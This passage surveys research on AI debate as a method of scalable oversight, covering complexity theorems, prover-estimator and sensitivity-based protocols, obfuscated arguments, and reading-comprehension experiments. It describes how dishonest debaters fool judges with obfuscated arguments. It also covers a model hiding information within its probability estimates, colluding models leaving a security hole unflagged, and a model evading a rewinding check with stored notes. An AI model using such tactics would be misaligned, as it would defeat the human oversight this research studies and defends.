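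Given six random pixels and no debate, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time, but this is not quite a fair comparison. Debate with commitment made its task easier by narrowing the choice from ten digits to two, but harder by letting the liar use whichever of the nine false digits worked best. Irving and colleagues also used a search program instead of trained debaters, and it could query the judge without limit.

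*Cross-examination* makes a debater commit to a meaning by questioning separate copies of it that cannot communicate. The reviewer can ask a copy of the coder that has not seen the later objections what the function does with an expired login. If different copies give different answers, the reviewer shows the judge the contradiction. If they agree, the coder cannot change that meaning later. This is hard to arrange with people, but Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that it is easy with a language model, because the same model can be asked again with the later messages removed. They note that in theory cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

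Commitment also allows a simpler kind of debate. Alice writes out the entire computation at once, Bob points to one wrong step, and the judge reads only that step and the earlier results it uses. The debaters don't need a series of splits, and the judge never has to read a full description of the halfway point, which might be enormous.

### How many bits must the judge read?

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define and calculate *debate query complexity* in *Debate is efficient with your time*. This is the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate together, that a judge must read to be sure of reaching the right verdict.

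They represent a computation as a *circuit*, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. The debate about a circuit with *s* gates goes as follows:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) bits.
4. The judge reads Alice's output for the gate and its two inputs, which takes 3 more bits, and checks whether they fit.

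(If Alice's own record ends in the answer Bob is defending, Bob can point to that instead.) The total is log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3 bits. A circuit with 2<sup>20</sup> gates (about a million) needs 20 + 3 = 23 bits, and doubling its size adds only one bit.

This works because, if Alice's final answer is wrong, there must be a first gate, in circuit order, with a wrong output. The inputs to that gate are right, so it fails the check, and Bob can point to it. If Alice has made no errors, every gate passes the check and Bob has nothing to point to.

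A judge can't do much better than this. Each bit the judge reads can determine which of two places the judge looks next, so a judge who reads *q* bits could reach at most about 2<sup>*q*</sup> places in total. If the answer depends on every one of a million input bits, the judge must read at least 20 bits.

The main theorem extends this to all of PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra information for each length of question. The number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of that length. The proof uses cross-examination twice. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out every step of the calculation the judge would use to decide who won. Bob points to one mistake in it, and the judge checks only that.

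The result leaves out most of what makes human oversight difficult. It assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob can find the bad gate among a million however hard the search is. It also assumes that the judge makes no errors, though a single misread bit could reverse the verdict. Everyone knows the circuit in advance, but nobody knows a circuit that computes a person's opinion about whether a contract is fair. The bit count excludes the million values that Alice has to write down. Even a few bits could take a person a long time to judge, since one bit may be the answer to a very hard question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power, judges whose workings are opaque, and questions about human values as open problems.

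### Debaters with limited computing power

The 2023 paper had already dealt with one of these limits, though without trying to count bits. Its main example is a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and nobody can afford to have an expert read every draft a model produces in training. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras looked for a protocol in which an honest debater can win with roughly the effort needed to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. They called it *doubly-efficient debate* because the honest debater's work is manageable and the judge's is much smaller.

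A task is a program with *T* steps, some of which require a human judgement. In the simplest version with cross-examination, A writes out the result of every step. B runs the program too, compares the results and points to a step that A got wrong. The judge checks that step, which takes at most one human judgement. The honest debater's work is O(*T* log *T*), roughly that of running the program once with some bookkeeping. Unlimited computing power doesn't help A lie, because any false record contains at least one wrong step, which B can find by comparison.

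During training, the debaters predict what a person would say at each step, and real people answer only the question in dispute. After training, the system consults no one and accepts A's answer unless B objects.

Human judgement is also noisy. Two reviewers may disagree about the same study, and one reviewer may change their mind. Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018 that, in a step-by-step check, this could let a dishonest debater choose a convenient but plausible outcome at each of many steps and arrive at a very unlikely result. In the doubly-efficient version, A instead states a probability for each outcome. Each debater then supplies a random number, and the two numbers together determine which outcome the debate continues with, so neither debater can choose it.

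The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan excludes studies with clear flaws. A leaves out one study and estimates that three-quarters of people would call it clearly flawed. If B disputes the estimate, the organisers ask a group of people whether the study is clearly flawed. A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three-quarters, and otherwise B wins.

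The guarantee here is weaker, in that an honest A wins at least 60% of the time when the claim is true, as does an honest B when it is false. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable. The program also must not be too sensitive to its human answers. If the probability of each human answer shifts by a small amount, the probability of the final result must shift by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements then depends on *K*<sup>2</sup> but not on the length of the program.

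A constant number can still be large. In the published protocol, the judge has to detect a difference of 1/600 between two probabilities even when *K* is 1, and the formula for the number of samples gives about 20 million human answers for one dispute. The proof only needs some fixed number to exist, and other constants would also work, but the theorem doesn't show that a handful of people could settle such a dispute.

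The greater drawback is that A must write out a complete argument in which a person could check every step. For the code change, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain in their prover-estimator paper, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. In the tree with ten subclaims per step, the coder would write all 111,110 subclaims instead of the 50 on the disputed path.

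The original game takes less work because the coder explains only what the reviewer disputes, but it also lets a dishonest coder split an easy claim into parts so hard that neither model can find the flaw. Writing down the full argument lets the reviewer recheck all the steps with about as much work as the coder took to produce them, but it limits the protocol to conclusions that have such an argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open the case where a very capable model reaches a correct answer by a computation that has no human-checkable record of manageable length. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and they do not know whether their results would hold if people were consistently wrong about some questions.

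*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) identifies another gap in the version for noisy judges. Because nobody can measure human opinion exactly, the judge has to tolerate small errors in A's probabilities. A could shift many of its estimates within this tolerance, and use the pattern to convey information unrelated to the question. In the paper's model, the amount of information A conveys this way can grow in proportion to the number of steps, while small distortions hardly affect A's chance of winning. The paper proposes an extra check for errors that persist over many steps, which limits this but gives the judge more work. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't show that any model has behaved this way. But the same freedom exists in ordinary debates, because a coder who wins using only true statements still chooses which ones the judge hears.

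### Could one model do without an opponent?

Complexity theorists have known since about 1990 that a polynomial-time judge who asks random questions can check any PSPACE computation with the help of a single untrusted model. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain why safety researchers added a second model. The older methods require an exact mathematical description of every step, so they fail when some steps are black boxes, such as a human judgement or a web search. The second model, acting as an opponent, solves this by leading the judge to one black-box question, which the judge can then ask.

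Chen and colleagues object that debate relies on two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. But the reviewer need not have an honest character if it is rewarded for exposing the coder's errors and able to expose them. Training with that reward still might not make the reviewer try to expose errors. If both models became disposed to leave a certain security hole in the code, the reviewer would raise no objection and the judge would have nothing to decide.

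Their alternative applies to *robust* computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the black-box answers is wrong. Suppose a conclusion can be false only if more than 5% of the answers behind it are wrong. A judge can then test it without a second model by checking 60 of those answers at random. If the conclusion is false, the chance that the judge finds no errors is less than 5%, because 0.95<sup>60</sup> is about 0.046.

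The single model must settle its answers before it learns which ones the judge will check. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, ensure this by saving a copy of the model's state, asking one question, and restoring the copy before asking the next. As in cross-examination, no answer can depend on the other questions. The method fails if the model can store notes somewhere the judge does not reset. In a test that reused the idea of a judge who sees only a few pixels of a digit, the verifier consulted this judge about 76 times for computations that would otherwise have needed up to 67 million consultations. The method saved running time only when the computation contained more than about seven million consultations, and only after a one-time preparation step.

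The code change is not robust in this sense. It can fail because of one library version, and a judge who checked 60 of 100,000 facts at random would have only a 0.06% chance of checking that one. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy to make tasks robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but it doesn't stop a program from depending on a single fact about the system it runs on.

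## What if neither debater can find the flaw?

In the dispute over the code change, the reviewer knew which library call to question. But a reviewer can be sure an argument is wrong somewhere without knowing where. The judge then hears one debater defend every step while the other objects only in general terms. The judge would hear much the same exchange if the argument were sound and the objector were dishonest.

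### Debates about physics

Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after running debates between people on physics questions about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or ambiguous. The researchers countered this by adding cross-examination and a fixed format for claims and objections. But dishonest debaters could still use an *obfuscated argument*, a false argument with so many steps, or such hard ones, that neither debater can find the flaw.

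A debater defending a false answer picks a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. At least one of these statements must be false, but neither debater knows which. The debater can then split each statement the same way. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 statements. If only one is false, an opponent who guesses at every split reaches it about once in 1,000 debates.

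As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, arguments with a flaw that neither debater could find existed for every physics question they were studying, and the judge had no easy way to recognise them. Honest arguments were also long. One had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and the debaters' probabilities for any of its end points were never further apart than 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater on such a point, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure.

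The judge cannot dismiss an argument just because it differs from how the debater reached the answer. Experts often reach answers through experience and intuition. If they then have to justify an answer to a layperson one checkable step at a time, they may produce a long argument whose weak points they don't know either.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would expose it if it were false. That requires the argument to be fairly small, or to hold unless many of its steps are wrong. They thought many important decisions would not have arguments like this. According to the research agenda of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, theory predicts that training models through debate will not make them approximately honest while this problem remains unsolved.

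### A number with factors that nobody can name

Prime numbers provide an example. If *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 leaves 64, which proves that 91 is not prime without revealing its factors, 7 and 13. Tests based on this idea are fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a similarly fast way to factor such numbers.

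Suppose a dishonest debater says that a large number of this kind is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater has run the test and knows that at least one range contains a factor, but can't tell which. The opponent then divides whichever range the honest debater disputes into ten smaller ones. The honest debater would have to factor the number to choose correctly every time.

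Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits. Its smaller factor has at most 1,024 binary digits, so halving the range of possible values about 1,024 times would isolate it. An honest debater who guesses which half contains the factor has roughly an even chance of being right each time.

They doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof behind the test would be much easier to find than a factor, so the opponent's failure to find a mistake counts as evidence. In the physics debates, the honest side had no such explanation.

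### Prover-estimator debate

The doubly-efficient protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids obfuscation by making a debater write out the whole argument. *Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, still splits claims into subclaims step by step, but the opponent no longer has to name the flaw and only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true.

1. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question. Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that her answer is right.
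2. Alice splits her claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together (for example, "exactly one of these is false").
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides whether the last claim is true.

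The scoring compares each of Bob's estimates with his next one. Suppose he gives a claim a probability of 20% and Alice says that is too low. If his probabilities for its subclaims then imply that the claim is 90% likely, Alice gains 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and Bob loses 0.7. If she had said "too high", she would have lost 0.7. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's next estimate, counting as 1 for true and 0 for false. Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which increases with the probability Bob gives her answer.

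Suppose Alice makes the false claim about the large number. Bob has run the test, so he gives her answer a probability near zero, and she gets almost no starting reward. When she lists her ten ranges, he says that exactly one contains the smaller factor and that each is equally likely, so he gives each claim of "no factor here" a 90% probability. If Alice picks one and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" also averages to zero, so the lie earns her almost nothing on average, even though Bob hasn't found the factor.

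If Alice's claim is true and Bob gives it a 20% probability, she says this is too low. If Bob then correctly gives her subclaims high probabilities, he contradicts his first estimate. Otherwise he underrates at least one of them, and Alice picks the one he underrates most. If he keeps underrating subclaims until the end, the judge's verdict contradicts him. Rewards grow each round, so Alice gains more when Bob is finally caught than she lost earlier.

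### What the theorem promises

The main theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the number of times Alice splits a claim, and let ρ measure how sensitive her argument is to errors in its subclaims.

- *Completeness*: if Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable enough, honesty earns her at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> on average, whatever Bob does.
- *Soundness*: whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that holds her average reward to at most *c*/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η, where *c* is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small error.

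With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, an honest Alice can earn 1/256 per debate. If she answers only 80% of questions correctly, Bob can limit her to about 0.8/256. She therefore does better by answering correctly, as long as η is much smaller than the difference between these two amounts.

Bob's strategy needs more computing power than Alice's, by a factor that doesn't depend on how hard her subclaims are. The proof starts Bob with uninformed probabilities, corrects them wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth, and shows that a limited number of corrections is enough. But finding the corrections requires the true answers, so nobody could use this procedure to train a model. The theorem establishes that a suitable Bob exists, but whether training would produce him remains open.

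The extra computing power can also be large. The bound on the size of Bob's strategy includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split, because Bob has to give a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. In the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory gives both players the same set of heuristics, as if they were copies of one model. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, she could steer the debate in ways Bob couldn't counter.

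### Why a true argument can lose

An argument is *stable* if its conclusion does not depend on small errors in its subclaims. Formally, it is ρ-stable if making each subclaim's true answer wrong with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold for every ε and however the errors are correlated.

A chain of ten steps that must all be true has ρ = 10. If exactly one step is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, then each step has only a 0.1 probability of being false, but the conclusion is certainly wrong. A majority vote can be much more stable. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the conclusion that most of the studies find this has ρ = 4.

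Bob can attack a true chain with the same numbers he used against the false claim about factors. He says that exactly one of the ten steps is false and gives each step a 90% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but Alice can show an error of only 0.1 on any single step. After three levels of such chains, that error shrinks to 0.001. Nobody who sees only these numbers can tell the true argument from the obfuscated one, so the protocol rejects both.

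Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback. Stability is necessary for completeness but not for soundness, so an unstable argument leads to rejecting true answers, not accepting false ones, at least on average. Alice also needs only one stable argument for each true answer, and training should push her to find it.

They suggest that Alice supply many tests when she defends a change to a program. A line-by-line defence depends on a long series of steps, and one wrong library version can invalidate it. If the tests run on the production system, the wrong version might make many of them fail, so Bob wouldn't have to suspect the library to see that something is wrong. Tests help less with a security hole that only one unusual input triggers, because nearly all of them would still pass.

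The July 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in the main theorem of the first preprint. The mistake was in the definition of stability, which limited errors in *conditional* probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. The new definition limits errors in *marginal* probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true taken by itself. In the ten-step chain, Bob gives the last step a marginal probability of 90%, but given that the first nine steps are true, he has to give it a probability of 0. If all ten are true, his marginal error is 0.1 and his conditional error is 1. Three of the paper's current authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the mistake and repaired the proof.

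### Checking one paper at random

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen also designed a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that has carried out a social science project and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most published papers on it are correct and support it.

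Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. If there is really no majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he will catch a false statement with probability at least 17/66, slightly more than one in four. But suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single false statement would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding it.

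The protocol lets Bob reject the second argument without finding a bad paper:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers must lead to her conclusion by a rule that everyone accepted in advance.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it.
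4. At the last level, the judge checks whether her answer is right.

The measure in step 2 is *fractional block sensitivity*, which comes from the study of how many parts of an input an algorithm must read. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that allows this. In the first case, it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority, so each of the 66 papers needs a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. In the second, one error is enough, so each of the 50 papers needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. If Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, and the total weight is at most ρ, he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. This is the same ρ as in the definition of stability.

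The saving grows with the number of levels. If Alice splits each claim into 99 subclaims, three levels deep, there are 99<sup>3</sup> = 970,299 end points. If each split has a sensitivity of at most 4, a false claim loses at least one debate in 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 on average. Alice would usually get away with a lie in a single debate, so the protocol has to run many times. The chance of catching her is at least 63% after 64 debates and at least 95% after 192.

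These figures assume that the judge never errs. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true end points, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 192 debates. A single loss would then no longer prove that she had lied. The protocol would have to distinguish an honest loss rate of 1% from a dishonest rate that might be as low as 1.6%, which would take many more debates.

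### How the two protocols compare

Both protocols handle the same class of arguments and require Alice to be able to answer her own subclaims, but they guarantee different things.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Fractional block sensitivity debate |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee against false claims | Lying lowers Alice's average reward over many questions | Repeated debates expose each false claim with high probability |
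| Bob's strategy | Depends on Alice's strategy | The same against every Alice |
| When honesty is best | For Alice, when Bob adapts to her (a *Stackelberg equilibrium*) | For both players, whatever the other does (a *dominant strategy*) |
| True but unstable argument | Alice can lose | Alice loses |

A few exceptions can break a guarantee that covers the average over questions. Prover-estimator debate has a second theorem, under which Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly once training has converged. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this theorem allows at most about one question in 25,600 on which Alice cannot answer her subclaims, and at most about the same number on which her argument is unstable. In the newer protocol, an unstable argument on one question does not affect the guarantee for another.

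Bob's task is also easier, because he only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not judge whether any of them is true. Li and colleagues expect models to learn a dominant strategy more reliably than one that has to keep adapting to an opponent, though their results are purely theoretical.

Chen and colleagues' robust computations fit the same pattern, because a conclusion that survives errors in up to 5% of its answers has a fractional block sensitivity of at most about 20. Their single-model method needs a complete description of the computation in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice develop her argument during the debate.

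### A limit on all such protocols

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Their lower bound treats human judgement as a black box that a protocol can consult but cannot look inside. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there are *d* levels, and all the end points are different questions. A checker that reaches the right verdict with probability 1 − ε must then consult human judgement at least (1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>*d*</sup> times.

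To be right 90% of the time with ρ = 4 and three levels, the checker needs at least 52 consultations. With three levels of ten-step chains, it needs 800, and there are only 1,000 end points. When one failed step makes the whole argument fail, the checker can do little better than check all of it.

The proof uses the fact that a sensitive argument has many small sets of end points that could each overturn the conclusion. A checker that consults few end points is likely to miss at least one of these sets. If the answers in that set change, the conclusion changes too, but the checker usually gets the same answers as before.

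The "checker" here is the judge and an honest Bob together, so the bound also counts Bob's consultations. Doubly-efficient debate does not contradict this bound, because although the judge may need only one human judgement, the debaters still have to work through the whole argument.

All the theoretical work on debate so far has treated human judgement as a black box, so Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires dropping this assumption. The older single-model proofs would require a protocol to read the code of a person's judgement, which they consider implausible. A weaker kind of structure might be enough. Chen and colleagues show that a judge needs to consult the black box only once if the box behaves like a simple polynomial, and any database can be converted into that form. They see this as a first step towards black boxes that a simple model could learn to predict, though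 nobody has shown that human judgement is one of them.

### Are real arguments stable?

Barnes responded to the first version of prover-estimator debate in the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's article. She praised the mathematics but argued that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. The original difficulty was telling long honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones, and a judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. A protocol should therefore be judged by how many true answers would survive, and she didn't think this one solved the physics examples from 2020.

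Brown-Cohen and Irving had made the same concession in the article, where they left open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice, and Irving agreed with Barnes in his reply. They did report a proof that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but it used the definition of stability that the 2026 version replaced. Someone would also have to establish that the evidence is independent, which can be difficult in practice because twenty studies may look like separate evidence even when they all rely on one faulty dataset.

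UK AISI's list of open problems, *Computational Complexity Theory*, adds that most real computations have at least one unstable point. For example, before collecting evidence on a vague question, a model has to decide what the question means, and a mistake there can ruin everything that follows. The theorems assume that everyone, including Bob, knows these unstable parts of the argument, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

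Barnes suggested that the honest debaters in 2020 may have used poor tactics, and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. She also thought a protocol might be able to tell whether the debaters *would* know where a flaw was if there were one. For example, mathematicians who understand a primality test can quickly judge a proposed lemma about it, but nobody can do this for a claim about a range of possible factors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that models prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and debate only the claims that rest on many pieces of imprecise evidence. This would remove one large source of unstable arguments, but a legal contract or a security review can also fail at a single point, and neither reduces to a formal proof.

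### Looking for obfuscation in experiments

The 2020 debates are still the main evidence that obfuscation arises in practice. They show that motivated people can construct obfuscated arguments, at least for physics questions, but not how often a model would find the same strategy in training.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate. They describe this as the first complete test of the protocol. The prover and the estimator began as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and debated answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages. Stronger models judged the final claims. The estimator learned from these verdicts after every round of training, and the prover after every fifth.

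Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Larger models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, did no better. In one debate that Guan and Hou print, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator put every probability near 50%.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. But the models may have been too weak to split a claim sensibly, a simpler explanation that fits the results equally well. The prover barely changed during training, so the experiment doesn't show what a well-trained prover would do. The debates were also shallow, and they included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't measure obfuscation.

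Irving thinks most experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect the problem. He wants datasets that test for obfuscated arguments, and UK AISI has called for new trials with human debaters and judges. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case, suggested one such dataset, in which the debaters, but not the judge, can see a textbook proof and debate whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that. Barnes would prefer fewer debates, with well-trained judges who study each one closely. She would check whether these judges reach the right answer almost every time, because a protocol can beat a baseline by a significant margin and still leave a dishonest debater plenty of arguments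 that work.

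## Does debate help a judge who has not seen the evidence?

Most experiments on debate measure whether judges answer more questions correctly after a debate than without one, which is a simpler matter than obfuscation. In the most common design, the debaters can read a story that the judge cannot.

### Questions about a hidden story

The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Researchers usually choose hard ones, which most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but everyone got right with unlimited time. One debater defends the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one.

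*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) prints the arguments for a question about the main concern of an alien ship in a story. The right answer is that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both sides quote the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The dishonest side argues that the masters are probably bounty hunters, because wanting captives unharmed is typical of them. The honest side replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes the ship saying that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

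In later experiments, software compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified if the words match exactly. Judges know to trust only verified quotations. The check in Radhakrishnan (2023), *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, also rejected quotations with innocent copying mistakes. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) note in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that without such a check, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

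A verified quotation proves only that the words are in the story. Both sides accurately quoted what the story says about the alien ship, and no quotation can prove that the story never mentions bounty hunters. Holland and colleagues note more generally that true evidence can still be framed to suggest a particular interpretation.

Because the stories are fiction, judges rarely know the answer in advance. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges began 91% of debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Their later accuracy therefore measures how well they can get the truth from two better-informed people, one of whom is defending a falsehood. It doesn't measure how well they would handle an argument that is too hard for them, since anyone who reads the story can answer the questions. Kenton and colleagues call withholding the text from the judge an artificial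 limit.

### Arguments written in advance

Parrish and colleagues ran the first two experiments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 freelance writers wrote arguments of up to 500 characters, each with one to three short quotations, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

The judges were 194 online workers, who earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents for a right answer. They had 90 seconds to search the story, so it was not completely hidden from them. They worked under three conditions in turn: with the story alone, with the story and the quotations, and with the arguments as well. For about half the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations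 and 71.7% with the arguments too. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of judges said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

The opposing arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other. In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues therefore hired writers to rebut them. They also allowed judges five minutes per judgement and kept only the best 16 of 32 judges. With the story and quotations, judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly. They scored 72.8% after reading the arguments and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals, which was not a significant difference. (Judges could also abstain.)

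### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues recruited 12 members of New York University's debate team, who took turns with six researchers and a master's student as debaters and judges. The judges never saw the story. They could question the debaters after each round, and they decided when to stop. Their score for each debate was

log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability they gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who stops at once and says 50% scores −1. Before the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who is 90% sure scores about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong. The rule therefore rewards judges for admitting doubt and for stopping once another round is unlikely to help.

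Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a significant difference (*p* = 0.04). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. The average score was −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy, where judges would have scored higher by reporting 50% confidence and stopping immediately.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and it often repeated itself. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, so judges chose the right answer in 87% of its dishonest consultancies.

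### Debates between models

A few months later, Khan and colleagues got better results from models, using copies of GPT-4-Turbo as debaters. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds, with the same limit on total length.

After a training and selection phase, 21 people judged 47 questions. They were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. Julian Michael, who led the earlier experiment, told Quanta Magazine that the models had become good enough at debating "that you could start to see some results".

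Khan and colleagues also varied the debaters' skill, by using different models and different numbers of draft arguments. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, which fits the concern about one-sided conversations in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In that study, arguing for the truth gave models a smaller advantage than it gave people, and the advantage might shrink further as models become more persuasive.

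The finding on persuasive debaters calls for caution. Radhakrishnan saw no strong relationship between debater strength and judge accuracy. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael points out that Khan and colleagues' model judge agreed with consultants about 90% of the time, which makes consultancy look especially bad. But he adds that the benefit of stronger debaters held up in later work with a better-calibrated judge.

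The debaters' training may also have given an unfair advantage to the side defending the correct answer. Developers train commercial models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. They made concessions less frequent by choosing wrong answers that were easier to defend, but they say it is unclear whether debate would work with models that are willing to deceive.

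### Why did the results differ?

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts in each experiment. The first row covers only the questions whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers.

| Experiment | No help | Quotations only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn, story searchable | 68 | 73 | – | 72 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns, story searchable | – | 75 | – | 72 |
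| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | – | – | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | – | – | 80 | 78 |
| Radhakrishnan, model judge, one turn, before training | 67 | – | – | 73 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60 | – | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | 48 | – | 54 | 76 |

The choice of baseline probably explains much of the difference. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has the quotations and can search the story. Khan and colleagues' judges started with only the question and got both quotations and arguments from the debate, so the 28-point gain for human judges includes the effect of both.

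The number of turns seems to matter less. Rebuttals didn't help Parrish and colleagues' judges, while Radhakrishnan's debaters raised accuracy with only opening statements, which they wrote without seeing each other's. Judges were equally accurate after one turn and two in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen and colleagues, 2024). In Khan and colleagues' experiments, extra rounds did not help a strong model judge and made weaker ones less accurate. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference. Human judges can still stop too soon. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, Michael and colleagues' judges had decided after one round, before either side could reply to the other.

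Time limits are not a convincing explanation either. In a pilot for the one-turn experiment, accuracy hardly changed between 60 and 120 seconds, and five minutes was not enough to make arguments useful in the two-turn experiment.

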